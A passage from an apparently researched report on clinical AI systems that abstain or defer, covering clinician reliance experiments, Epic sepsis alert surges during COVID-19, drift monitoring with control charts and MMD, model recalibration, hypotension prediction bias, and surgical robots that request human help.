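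Every participant treated three patients without AI and then six with it. One group saw every prediction. The other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of any wrong prediction. The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide what to hide, and also hid a few correct predictions to make the filter imperfect. About 89% of the hidden predictions were wrong, probably a much higher share than a real detector would achieve. The table covers only decisions where the filter would hide the prediction.

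| | No AI | Prediction shown | Told that the model defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated patients who did not need it | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed patients who needed treatment | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the predictions eliminated the extra unnecessary treatment, but clinicians still missed needed treatment as often as when the predictions were shown. Among 100 patients who needed a treatment, clinicians missed 31 without AI and 42 when they knew the AI had deferred. This increase was statistically significant, but the remaining gap in overall accuracy was not.

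Participants may have read a deferral as "no sign of this disease", even though each had confirmed that it did not mean this. Or the predictions still on the screen may have drawn their attention to the other diseases. A sepsis monitor has only one output, so only the first explanation would apply to it. Fatigue may also have contributed, because the cases without AI always came first.

Among clinicians who had never used decision-support software, the rate of missed treatments was 13 percentage points higher after the AI deferred than without AI. Among those who had used it, the increase was 2 points. Practice with such tools may help, but the clinicians who had used them were also older and included more physicians, and the study was too small to test the difference properly.

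### Silence, a message or a doubtful prediction

A system that abstains can display nothing, announce that it is abstaining, or show its prediction with a warning. The clinician experiments provide little evidence about the first option. In the respiratory failure study, participants treated the "no AI" patients before they had seen the tool, so they had no reason to notice that anything was missing. If a nurse takes the absence of a prediction as reassurance and fails to act, *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* would class this form of automation bias as an omission error.

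In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021), 198 lay participants recruited online looked for animals in 80 wildlife camera photographs. A model had deferred on all of these photographs, and its predictions were right for half of them. Participants were correct 58.4% of the time when they saw nothing from the model and 61.9% when they learned only that it had deferred. Accuracy was about 59% when they saw both the deferral message and the prediction, and about 56% when they saw only the prediction. When they saw only the prediction and it was wrong, accuracy was 41.9%, which is worse than chance.

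Bondi and colleagues think the deferral message made people concentrate harder because they thought the photograph was difficult. The clinicians in the respiratory failure study also rated deferred cases as harder, but they did not do better. A message that helps people spot a distant animal in a photograph may not help a doctor who already knows that the patient is difficult. Bondi and colleagues doubted that their result would apply to other tasks or to experts.

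A warning may not be enough to stop people from following a bad prediction. The review *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes work on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice even after being told the system was unreliable.

What clinicians want from a system depends on why it is uncertain. In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 136 US prescribing clinicians about software that would prescribe drugs on its own and pass uncertain cases to them. If the case was ambiguous, they preferred a summary of the competing options. If the model had been trained on too few similar patients, their preference shifted toward no recommendation. The 67-year-old woman would fall into the first group and the two-year-old into the second.

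These are stated preferences, however, and a list of options did not help the physicians in Sivaraman and colleagues' experiment. The group shown the two or three treatments that the model rated best chose an optimal one 47.9% of the time, almost the same as without AI. They picked listed treatments more often than unaided physicians did, whether the list was good or poor, and some found it frustrating to see opposing suggestions side by side. A conformal prediction set with two outcomes gives a doctor a similar list. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that it is still unclear how such sets affect decisions compared with other displays of uncertainty.

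A moderate risk score can prompt a sensible next step. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), clinicians working through sepsis cases used moderate scores to decide what further information to gather. They often gave a small amount of fluid and watched the response rather than say they were unsure. This approach suits an adult whose condition is ambiguous, but if the patient is unfamiliar to the system, the score that prompted the fluid may be meaningless.

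A message can also identify the unusual measurement. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) included an experiment in which 800 lay participants estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Half of them saw a red warning whenever an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, with a request to take this into account. The bedside equivalent would be "blood pressure unusually high for this lactate: check the sensor". None of the clinician experiments above included such an instruction, but it seems worth testing in intensive care because Festor and colleagues' physicians did not return to the chart unprompted.

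There is even less evidence from surgery. *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* reports which displays surgeons preferred for a single still image, so it cannot show what they would do during an operation. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a review of software that labels structures during gallbladder removal, advises designers to distinguish visible structures from those the software has inferred. It also warns against wording that a surgeon could take as permission to cut.

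### Can abstaining earn trust?

Kompa and colleagues argue that abstention should make doctors trust a model more. Doctors already ask colleagues about unusual patients, so a model that flags such patients for a second look would fit the way they work. If the flagged predictions are less reliable, doctors will learn over time which predictions they can accept. Kompa and colleagues also argue that abstaining need not hide anything, because the hospital can still display the score and use "I don't know" to call a person to the case.

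Dermatologists in one online experiment had room to trust the AI more. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that when their own answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they switched to the AI's answer only 10% of the time. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 86% of the time.

The most direct test of the argument about trust used lay participants. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had 455 people make eight personal finance decisions with AI advice. For about half of them, the message "No advice available" replaced the advice on two of the first six decisions. The researchers then measured how often people switched to the recommended option in the last two decisions. Among the 115 who rated their own financial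 skills highest, abstention raised the switching rate from 38.2% to 53.3%. Among the others, the rate fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, a drop that could be due to chance.

Senior doctors may resemble the confident group, and junior doctors or nurses the other one, but nobody has tested this. The comparison is also flawed for the present purpose, because where one group got no advice, the other was advised to choose a second, equally good option, even if their first choice had been fine. Some of the confident participants may have lost patience with this needless correction, which would make abstention look better than it would against ordinary advice. And because the software abstained at random, participants could not learn that abstentions carried meaning, which is the core of Kompa and colleagues' argument.

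More trust is also dangerous when some of the remaining predictions are wrong. A novelty score cannot flag a wrong prediction for a patient who looks familiar, and staff who believe the system withholds its bad answers may check that prediction less carefully. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence. When later suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers.

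The wildlife experiment suggests that keeping the score visible would cancel much of the benefit of the message, but Sivaraman and colleagues' results suggest the opposite for treatment doses. A reasonable compromise would be to show the score for ambiguous patients and hide it for unfamiliar ones until the clinician has recorded an assessment. The physicians in Festor and colleagues' study chose their own doses before they saw the AI's.

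### Ignored flags and lost practice

These experiments all lasted minutes or hours, whereas an ICU nurse could face several flags every shift. The evidence on repeated interruptions comes from real workplaces, but it concerns advice and alerts rather than abstentions. Wolczynski and colleagues cite research on clinical decision support in which clinicians who received large numbers of recommendations grew fatigued and accepted substantially fewer of them. They also cite a field study in which radiologists in two of three departments stopped using an AI tool because its output took too much effort to evaluate. Abstaining reduces this burden only if each abstention takes less attention than the prediction it replaces, and a flag that requires a full review takes more.

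The mix of flagged patients can also distort judgment. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) trained three deferral methods on chest X-rays where about 3% of images belonged to the rarer class. When the methods deferred on 10% of all cases, they deferred on 38% to 48% of the rare ones. The researchers then had 226 lay participants classify 150 deferred images of galaxies. Participants who saw mostly one type made more mistakes on that type than those who saw a balanced mix, probably because they expected a more even split and began to doubt correct answers.

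Pesenti and colleagues also describe the better-known prevalence effect, in which people overlook targets that rarely appear. Researchers have found it among airport security staff and in breast cancer screening. This effect is probably the greater danger with COMPOSER's flags, since almost none of the flagged hours would come before sepsis. A nurse who has reviewed 50 flagged hours and found nothing is likely to look less closely at the next.

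Clinicians may also get worse at handling the cases a system passes to them. If a model handles most of the familiar patients, clinicians get less practice at recognizing ordinary sepsis, which they need to know well to spot an exception. This worry is plausible but almost untested. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, found that the studies it covered seldom discussed the loss of skills and never tracked it systematically over time. One interview-based ICU study suggested that more automation may leave clinicians less able to notice the system's errors.

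A risk monitor replaces less of clinicians' work than a system that prescribes, because nurses and doctors still examine every patient. A unit could further protect their skills by asking them to write down their own risk estimate before the score appears, for a small random sample of familiar patients. This would delay warnings by a few minutes at most, and comparing the estimates from year to year would show whether staff were losing the ability to judge risk themselves, which the fallback depends on.

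## What can a hospital do when its whole patient population changes?

Sending unfamiliar patients to a clinician works only while they are a minority. If most of a hospital's patients are suddenly unfamiliar, a detector that checks patients one by one may flag nearly everybody, and the fallback has to apply to the whole system. The best-documented case is from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

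### The Epic alerts in spring 2020

Epic, which makes hospital record software, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, meant as the percentage chance of sepsis within six hours. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) collected these scores from four health systems and aligned them by the date of the first COVID-19 case. They counted an alert when a score reached 6, with at most one per patient per day.

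| Week starting, in days from the first case | Inpatients | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| −21 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% in the week starting 21 days before the first case to 21% in the week starting 21 days after it. Total alerts rose by 43%, even though the number of inpatients fell by 35%.

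Wong and colleagues caution that the rise in the share of patients setting off alerts may reflect cancelled elective surgery and sicker patients among those who remained. Cancelled surgery can't explain the whole rise. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have set off an alert, their absence would have raised the share only to 14% and would not have increased the number of alerts. The hospitals must also have been treating patients who set off more alerts.

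Those alerts may have been correct, since many COVID-19 patients were dangerously ill. The study did not measure accuracy, so its results can't show whether the model was failing or the patients were sicker. Wong and colleagues point out that even a correct alert could have led to the wrong response, because many hospitals had designed their sepsis procedures for bacterial infections.

Nurses at the University of Michigan, one of the four health systems, reported far too many alerts. The hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission. Karandeep Singh, who led the health system's clinical AI committee, recalls in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that the number of alerts felt "untenable" to the nurses. Staff, rather than a statistical detector, noticed the change, and the fallback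 was to switch the alerts off and return to usual care.

### What did the pause cost?

Michigan researchers tested a widely used proprietary sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, reports an AUROC of 0.63. The model set off alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 sepsis cases. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, only 12% of the patients with an alert went on to have sepsis.

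Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. Part of the gap comes from how Epic defined sepsis. It identified cases from billing codes and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, so a prediction could count as correct even if staff had already recognized the sepsis.

The most useful measure of what patients would lose during a pause is the number of septic patients the model flagged who did not receive antibiotics promptly, since an alert could have helped them. There were 183 over the study's 45 weeks, or about four a week, compared with about 150 flagged stays a week. Probably at most four patients a week would benefit from the alerts, since an alert does not guarantee faster treatment.

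The estimate comes from an ordinary year, though. In April 2020, overworked staff may have missed more sepsis than usual, which would have made a correct alert more valuable. They also had less time to sort correct alerts from false ones. Pausing this model probably did little harm, but pausing a model that finds most cases early could do much more. A hospital can only judge that harm if it has measured the model on its own patients before the emergency.

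### Setting a limit on the weekly rate

A control chart, a tool from factory quality control, plots a number at regular intervals and marks the range in which it normally stays. *State of the AI* (2026) describes a hospital program that uses such charts in its weekly checks of radiology software. The plotted number can be the share of patients with an alert or the share of cases on which a model abstains.

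Suppose a 20-bed ICU uses a model like COMPOSER, which rejects about a quarter of patient-hours. Over 20 ordinary weeks, its weekly rejection rate averaged 25%, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The usual upper limit is three standard deviations above the average:

limit = 25% + 3 × 2% = 31%

If the weekly rates follow a bell curve, the rate will exceed 31% by chance about once in 14 years. It would exceed a limit of two standard deviations, or 29%, about every ten months.

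The standard deviation should be calculated from past weeks, not from the formula for independent cases. The unit makes 3,360 hourly predictions a week, so that formula would give a standard deviation of 0.75 percentage points and a limit of 27.2%. But a single unusual patient can fail the test for days, so real rates vary more, and about one ordinary week in eight would exceed that limit.

A gradual change can stay below the weekly limit of 31%, for example if the rate is 28%, 29%, 30% and 30% in four successive weeks. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart catches such a change by keeping a running total. Each week, the unit adds the difference between the rate and 26%, which is half a standard deviation above the average, and resets the total to zero if it turns negative. In this example, the total is 2, 5 and then 9 points, so a chart with a limit of 8 points signals a change in the third week.

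The published Epic figures allow the same calculation on real data. In the eight weeks before the first case, the share of patients with an alert averaged 9.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.43 points, which puts the limit at 10.3%. The share reached 10.6% in the week starting on day 7, so a chart would have given a signal one to two weeks before Michigan's pause. However, the share had gone up because the wards were emptying, and the number of alerts had not yet risen.

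A second chart, showing the number of alerts, would have had a limit of 1,047 a day. The count passed this only in the week starting on day 21, which is when Michigan acted, so the chart would have been no faster than the nurses. The first chart would have reacted to cancelled operations. A single hospital's figures also vary more than the total for 24 hospitals, so its limits would have to be wider.

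A chart needs a lower limit too, because a failing model can produce too few alerts. In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) recorded every prediction of BEACON, a model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure in an ICU in Bern. For predictions made within eight hours before a patient's circulation failed, the average predicted risk was 18% when the last lactate test was less than two hours old, but only 1% when it was more than 22 hours old. If a surge of patients leaves staff with less time for blood tests, such a model will produce fewer alerts while the danger to patients grows.

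### Comparing recent patients with earlier ones

Alert rates reveal a change only if it moves patients across the alert threshold. A more sensitive check compares the full data from recent patients with data from a reference group. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, using the records of 143,049 patients in general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals. Their model used laboratory tests, imaging reports and administrative data to predict each day whether a patient would die in hospital within the next two weeks.

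They first ran both groups of patients through the model and kept only its predicted probabilities. They then compared the two sets using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which rests on a measure of how similar two cases are:

MMD² = (average similarity within the reference group) + (average similarity within the recent group) − 2 × (average similarity between the groups)

If recent patients resemble the reference patients as much as they resemble each other, the result is close to zero. If the similarity is 0.8 within each group but only 0.6 between them, the result is 0.8 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.4. To test whether chance could explain such a value, a program can shuffle all the cases into two random groups many times and count how often the result is at least as large. The hospital can do all of this without knowing which patients died.

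The length of the period a hospital examines can determine whether it detects a change in its patients. When Subasri and colleagues compared the whole pandemic period with earlier years, their test detected no shift because pooling several months had diluted the change. When they used a 14-day window that moved forward one day at a time, the test detected a shift in April 2020, during the first wave. However, testing a short window every day also produces false alarms. If each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the hospital will get one on three or four days a year, though overlapping windows tend to bunch these days together.

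The method also found changes that nobody would notice at the bedside. When the number of tests for BNP, a marker of heart strain, and D-dimer, a marker of blood clotting, changed at one hospital, the AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. The method detected no shift after two other hospitals upgraded their troponin test for heart damage. Because it uses only the model's predictions, the method detects only changes that affect them. This avoids needless alarms, but like a novelty score, the method will miss a new treatment that changes only who survives.

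All of this work used stored records, but Noori and colleagues describe a detector in live use. The Israeli health provider Clalit uses a model to choose chronically ill patients for follow-up by nurses. In mid-2023, Clalit's monitoring software detected a change in the values of one blood enzyme, and investigators traced it to a new test kit introduced that March. Detection took a few months, but the change was nearly harmless. After 18 months without a correction, only about 1% of patients would have had a predicted risk that was off by more than one percentage point. A detected shift is therefore a reason to investigate rather than to switch the model off.

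### Checking predictions against outcomes

The most direct check is to compare the model's predictions with what happened to patients, but outcomes take time. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (2022) suggests tracking an earlier outcome instead, such as five-day survival for a model that predicts 30-day survival. In a fast-moving epidemic, even five days plus the time to collect enough cases is a long wait.

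Treatment after an alert also distorts the outcomes. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how this can make a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis appear to overestimate the risk.

Suppose 100 patients each have a true risk of 30%, and treatment after the alert prevents a third of the cases. Only 20 patients then develop low blood pressure. If the hospital recalibrates the model to these results, the model will give similar future patients a score of 20%. With an alert threshold of 25%, these patients will no longer trigger alerts, staff will no longer treat them early, and their risk will return to 30%. This error is larger for models whose alerts prevent more cases.

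A prediction can also help cause the outcome it predicts. In another example from Balcarcel and colleagues, a hospital withholds artificial lung support from patients whose predicted survival is below 10%. More of these patients die as a result, and a model retrained on those deaths predicts even lower survival.

A pause removes part of this problem. If the software keeps calculating scores without showing them, the outcomes again reflect usual care, and the hospital can measure how the model would have performed on its new patients.

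### Recalibrating and retraining

When an abrupt shift affects a model already in use, *dashi* (2026), a paper on software for detecting such shifts, recommends an urgent review, then recalibration or retraining, depending on the data available. It also recommends suspending automated use until the model is safe again. Recalibration changes the risk that each score represents, which can correct a model that overestimates everyone's risk, but it leaves the ranking of patients essentially unchanged. Retraining fits the model again, so it can also correct the ranking, but it needs far more data.

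de Hond, Kant and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Readmission or Death After Discharge From the ICU*, measured the effect of both in Leiden. They tested Pacmed Critical, a commercial model that estimates the risk that a patient will return to intensive care or die within a week of leaving it. Its developers had trained it in Amsterdam, where its AUROC was 0.78. The two Dutch university hospitals treat similar patients, yet in Leiden the AUROC was 0.72. After retraining on Leiden records from 2011 to 2015, it was 0.79 on patients from 2018 and 2019. Adding two more years of records brought no further gain.

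The researchers recalibrated the models with isotonic regression, which replaces each score with the rate of events observed among patients with similar scores, while never giving a higher score a lower rate. This largely corrected the predicted risks of both the original model and the retrained ones.

To find out how much retraining adds to recalibration, they calculated the net benefit:

net benefit = (correct warnings − false warnings × t / (1 − t)) / number of patients

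Here t is the risk at which a doctor would delay a discharge. With t = 10%, nine false warnings cancel out one correct warning. At that threshold, the net benefit was about 0.010 for the recalibrated Amsterdam model and 0.015 for the retrained one. The difference is equivalent to five more correct warnings per 1,000 discharges with no extra false ones.

The retrained model performed worse for some Leiden patients than its average suggests. About 79% of the patients were surgical, and the model's AUROC for them was 0.79. For internal medicine patients it was only 0.62, with an uncertainty range of 0.44 to 0.79, so the model may be no better than guessing for this group.

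Leiden is also a much easier case than a pandemic. The hospital had nine years of records, though they contained only 577 readmissions or deaths, about 64 a year. A hospital facing a new disease has a few weeks of data and few known outcomes, which might be enough to adjust an alert threshold but not to retrain a model. De Hond and colleagues left out 2020 because COVID-19 had changed both the patients and their care.

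Gradual change gives a hospital more time to respond. In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2022), the AUROC of a sepsis model trained on Boston ICU patients from 2008 to 2010 fell by 0.090 when it was tested on patients from 2017 to 2019. Across four prediction tasks, training on data up to 2016 recovered as much as 0.049, but these models still scored up to 0.071 below models trained on data from 2017 to 2019. As in the tests at new hospitals, training methods designed to make models more robust to change gave no consistent gain.

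Subasri and colleagues automatically updated their model whenever the detector found a shift. The best version used the previous 60 days of data, and training for too long erased what the model had learned earlier. They report that updating raised the AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic, compared with leaving the model unchanged. A gain that large is possible only if the unchanged model had dropped to 0.56 or lower, and nothing else in the paper suggests such a drop. Updating may well have helped, but the reported size of the gain is doubtful.

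### Switching the alerts back on

A hospital can sometimes silence some alerts and keep the rest. In Bern, clinicians complained about frequent alarms just after admission, and the log showed that 16.5% of BEACON's alarms came in the first hour. Patients who later deteriorated set off no more of these early alarms than patients who stayed stable. The unit now withholds alarms during that hour only. As in Michigan, staff noticed the problem first, but in Bern the unit was able to use the log to make a much narrower fix.

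Michigan eventually resumed its Epic alerts and has since replaced the model. Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at Michigan and three other health systems, where the old model continued to run silently for comparison. The new version performed better at every site, with AUROCs from 0.82 in Michigan to 0.92 in Cleveland.

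Even after local adjustment, the threshold needed to detect 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 in Michigan to 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few. At its own threshold, Michigan's PPV was only 13%. The new version gives no usable score during a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, which left 30% of Michigan's septic patients without one before they met the criteria for sepsis. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organizations were still using the original model.

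## How are unfamiliar situations handled during surgery?

A hospital can spend weeks recalibrating a sepsis model, but during an operation, blood pressure can collapse within minutes, and a robot's needle can tear tissue in less than a second. However, an anesthesiologist watches the patient throughout, and a surgeon stands at the table or sits at the robot's console, so the fallback is usually a person already in the room. This works only if the warning comes early enough and that person is ready to act on it.

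### Predicting low blood pressure under anesthesia

Anesthetic drugs relax the blood vessels and can weaken the heartbeat, so blood pressure often falls during surgery. Researchers commonly define hypotension as a mean arterial pressure (the average over the whole heartbeat) below 65 mmHg. The Hypotension Prediction Index, a commercial product, uses the shape of the arterial pressure trace to estimate how likely hypotension is in the next few minutes. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Perioperative Planning and Management of Liver Resection*, the index's developers reported a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 87% at 15 minutes ahead.

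Enevoldsen and Vistisen argue in *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated* (2022) that the developers' choice of cases made the index look better than it is. In the selected data, a pressure below 75 mmHg was always followed by hypotension. Real patients often spend time between 65 and 75 mmHg and then recover, but the data contained no such periods.

Suppose 1,000 moments from past operations include 100 that came shortly before hypotension. The blood pressure was already below 75 mmHg in 70 of these and in 200 of the other 900. An alarm that sounds below 75 mmHg has a sensitivity of 70%, a specificity of 78% and a PPV of 26%. If the developers leave out those 200 moments, the specificity and PPV of the same alarm both rise to 100%, even though it only reads the current pressure.

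Leaving out those moments is a little like abstaining on them without reporting the answer rate. But no monitor could leave out the same moments at the bedside, because the selection depends on what happened next. It keeps the low pressures that led to hypotension and drops the ones that did not, and an anesthesiologist who sees a reading of 70 doesn't yet know which kind it is.

Enevoldsen and Vistisen reason that the index's accuracy is probably exaggerated too, because the current pressure contributes to the index. They present this as a hypothesis because the exact algorithm is a trade secret. The accompanying editorial, *The Promise and Challenges of Predictive Analytics*, calls the reported accuracy unrealistically high. In *The Effect of Selection Bias*, Yang, Celi and colleagues (2025) studied the same problem in a deep learning model, using real-world samples from a public database.

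*Predictive ability of hypotension prediction index and machine learning methods*, a meta-analysis, is much more favorable. It concludes that the index predicts hypotension very well and that using it shortens hypotension. But pooling studies can't remove a bias they share, and Enevoldsen and Vistisen consider the other validation studies similarly flawed. The effect on duration is separate evidence, but an alarm set at 75 mmHg might also shorten hypotension by prompting earlier treatment. The meta-analysis also reports an asymmetric funnel plot for this effect, which can mean small studies with disappointing results went unpublished.

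*Towards reliable prediction of intraoperative hypotension* puts the range from 65 to 75 mmHg back into the data and compares a neural network with a plain pressure threshold across hospitals. If a model barely beats the threshold, the monitor can abstain and fall back on the threshold with little loss.

The Hemodynamic Stability Index, the intensive care model, gives no score without a heart rate and a systolic pressure, and a hypotension monitor could abstain in the same way. Such a rule would often apply in an operating room, where the pressure trace is useless while someone flushes the line or draws blood from it, and the reading shifts if the table moves and the sensor doesn't. *Machine Learning Methods for the Prediction of Intraoperative Hypotension with Biosignal Waveforms* describes models that predict hypotension five minutes ahead from four signals: arterial pressure, the heart's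 electrical activity, the pulse trace from a finger clip and exhaled carbon dioxide. More signals can improve predictions, but each one can also fail, so such a model needs a rule for what to do when any of them is missing.

A signal check would not help when the anesthesiologist deliberately lowers the blood pressure to limit bleeding, as some operations require, because the trace may look familiar even though an alarm would be pointless. The Hemodynamic Stability Index had a similar problem in neurological units.

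### Gestures, phases and tissues on video

Surgical video is harder to check than a pressure reading, because an image has no range of normal values. Kiyasseh, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Quantification of Robotic Surgeries with Vision-Based Deep Learning*, built an early system that could abstain. They trained it to recognize six gestures that surgeons use to separate nerves from the prostate before removing it, such as peeling tissue, placing a clip and cutting without heat (a "cold cut"). They ran it on 154 unlabeled videos of this step, one second at a time. Ten networks, trained on slightly different data, each gave a probability for every gesture. The system averaged these probabilities and abstained if the entropy of the average was too high, so that it would skip rare gestures and unexpected events.

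The researchers checked 800 of the system's predictions against the video. Between 40% and 90% were correct, depending on the gesture and on which side of the prostate the surgeon was working. Accuracy was lowest for cold cuts on the right side, because the system had been labeling hot cuts, in which the surgeon uses heat, as cold cuts. Hot cuts were not among the six gestures, so the rule was supposed to catch them as unfamiliar. The ten networks probably agreed because a hot cut looks much more like a cold cut than like any of the other five gestures.

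*Meta-SurDiff* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied software that recognizes the phase of an operation while it is under way. The researchers tested it on 40 videos of gallbladder removal, which has seven phases. The model starts from random noise and refines it into a prediction, so it can give different answers for the same frame. The researchers generated 100 answers per frame and used a statistical test to classify the model as confident or uncertain about each frame. The model was right on 91.2% of the frames where it was confident and 50.8% of those where it was uncertain.

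Only 134 frames in the whole test set counted as uncertain. Videos in this collection average about 38 minutes, so at one frame per second, 40 of them would contain about 92,000 frames, with roughly 8,000 errors. Withholding the 134 uncertain frames would remove 66 of those errors, or less than 1%. For the first phase of the operation, the model was right on only 39% of the frames it classed as confident. The researchers suggest referring uncertain frames to experts, which would take very little of the experts' time but leave nearly all of the errors unreviewed.

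Errors in interpreting surgical video matter most when a surgeon might act on them immediately. Keyhole surgery often begins with an optical trocar, a tube with a camera inside that the surgeon pushes through the layers of the abdominal wall. Pushing too far can injure the bowel or a large blood vessel. In *Spatiotemporal Recognition of Abdominal Wall Layers During Optical Trocar Entry*, Athreya, Melehy and colleagues (2026) used 71 recordings to train a system that divides the round camera image into 28 sectors and labels each as one of nine tissues.

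The system labeled 64.6% of sectors correctly. When a sector reached the peritoneum, the thin lining of the abdominal cavity, or anything deeper, the system signaled this too early in 44% of cases and missed it in about 5%. It almost never identified the fat just in front of the lining, which would give the last warning before the cavity. This version can't run during an operation because it uses later frames to correct earlier ones.

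The study illustrates a difficulty with adding a rule for abstaining. The researchers used the known order of the layers to smooth the labels over time, which made the labels more accurate but the probabilities far too extreme. For the strictest version, they had to divide the log-probabilities by about 70 to make the probabilities match how often the labels were correct. With two candidate tissues, this turns a probability of 99.99% into 53%. If a developer used the uncorrected probabilities and told the system to abstain below 90%, it would rarely abstain. The final version mixes some of the unsmoothed probabilities back in, but its log loss of 1.69 was still worse than the 1.23 of a simpler version that labeled fewer sectors correctly.

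### A robot that asks for help

Surgeons now steer robots from a console, but researchers are trying to automate parts of the work. A robot that moves tissue by itself can do harm before anyone reads a warning. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (Thompson, Koe and colleagues, 2025), a study from the University of Utah, tested a robot that can call a person when it is likely to fail.

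The robot's task was to pull a piece of meat into a target shape. A depth camera records the tissue's current shape as a cloud of points. A network called DeformerNet calculates the robot's next movement from this shape, the target shape and the place where the gripper holds the tissue. The robot makes that movement, and the cycle repeats until the calculated movement is close to zero. The network's 11,566 training examples all came from simulations of a box-shaped object.

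The robot still succeeded in all 20 trials on chicken when the grip was good and the target simple. It succeeded in only one of 15 later trials, which involved a bad grip, an unfamiliar tissue shape or a target that required folding.

To detect such failures, the team trained five networks and used the average of their movements to steer the robot. The disagreement about position is

V = (1/5) Σᵢ ‖pᵢ − p̄‖²

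where pᵢ is the change in position that network i proposes and p̄ is the average. In 30 trials, the size of V hardly differed between successes and failures. The change in V after the first movement separated them much better:

change = V(after the first movement) − V(before it)

In successful trials, the disagreement usually fell more steeply. The team chose a threshold of −0.310 for the change. If the disagreement starts at 1.0 and drops to 0.5, the change is −0.5 and the robot continues. If it drops only to 0.9, the change is −0.1 and the robot asks a person to take over.

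A likely explanation is that a good first movement brings the tissue closer to the target, so the networks disagree less. With a bad grip, the tissue doesn't get closer and the disagreement persists. The drawback is that the robot has to move the tissue once before it can ask for help.

The team calculated a similar signal for rotation, then tested both in 20 new trials on chicken and 20 on beef. On its own, the robot would have succeeded in 19 of the 40 trials.

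| Signal | Requests in the 21 failures | Requests in the 19 successes | Trials left to the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 19 | 4 | 17 |
| Rotation | 19 | 8 | 13 |
| Either | 20 | 9 | 11 |

Thompson and colleagues report a success rate of 95% with the position signal, compared with 47.5% for the robot alone. The 95% includes tasks that a person finished. Of the 40 tasks, the robot completed 15, a person completed 23, and two failed because the robot did not ask for help. The robot completed fewer tasks with the signal than without it because it handed over four that it would have completed. Thompson and colleagues also report that the signal allowed the robot to work alone in 78.9% of trials, but this is 15 of the 19 trials in which it would have succeeded, not 15 of all 40.

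The robot failed in more than half of these trials, so a larger share of its requests were necessary than would be in routine use. If it failed only one task in 20 and the signal worked equally well, it would make about 45 necessary requests and 200 unnecessary ones in 1,000 tasks. Only 18% of its requests would then be necessary, compared with 83% in the experiment.

The team also tried Monte Carlo dropout, but the robot failed all ten trials, even in familiar conditions. Switching off units at random evidently disturbed its movements too much. The team ran the remaining trials with only the five networks, so those trials can't show whether dropout would have given a useful warning.

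In another ten trials, a person steered one robot arm while the networks steered the other. Only one trial needed help. The rotation signal produced a request for help only in that trial, while the position signal produced seven requests. The position signal therefore did worse with two arms, although it had done better with one. But with only one failure, these trials provide almost no evidence of how often either signal would miss a failure.

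### Limiting the movement itself

A second safeguard can restrict what a robot does even if nobody has noticed that the situation is unfamiliar. *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (Empleo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) combines this safeguard with an ensemble, a group of networks that learn the same task. In the paper's simulation, a robot pushes a curved needle through a practice pad. The networks learned to do this from about 100 demonstrations by a scripted expert. Each network uses the camera image and the arm's position to propose the next eight steps. The proposals are averaged, and the robot carries out some of the resulting steps. If the networks disagree much more than they do in familiar conditions, the system is meant to return control to the surgeon.

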